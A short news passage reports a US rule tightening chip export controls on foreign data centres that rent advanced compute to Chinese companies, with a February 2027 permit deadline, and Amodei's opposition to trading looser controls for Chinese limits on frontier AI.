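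The United States has tightened its chip controls with a rule, in effect since 19 November, that covers foreign data centres renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. According to VOA, the government said on 1 December that some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Washington could offer easier permit terms in return for Chinese limits on frontier AI development. Amodei advises against such trades because he wants the United States to seek coordination with China without loosening export controls.
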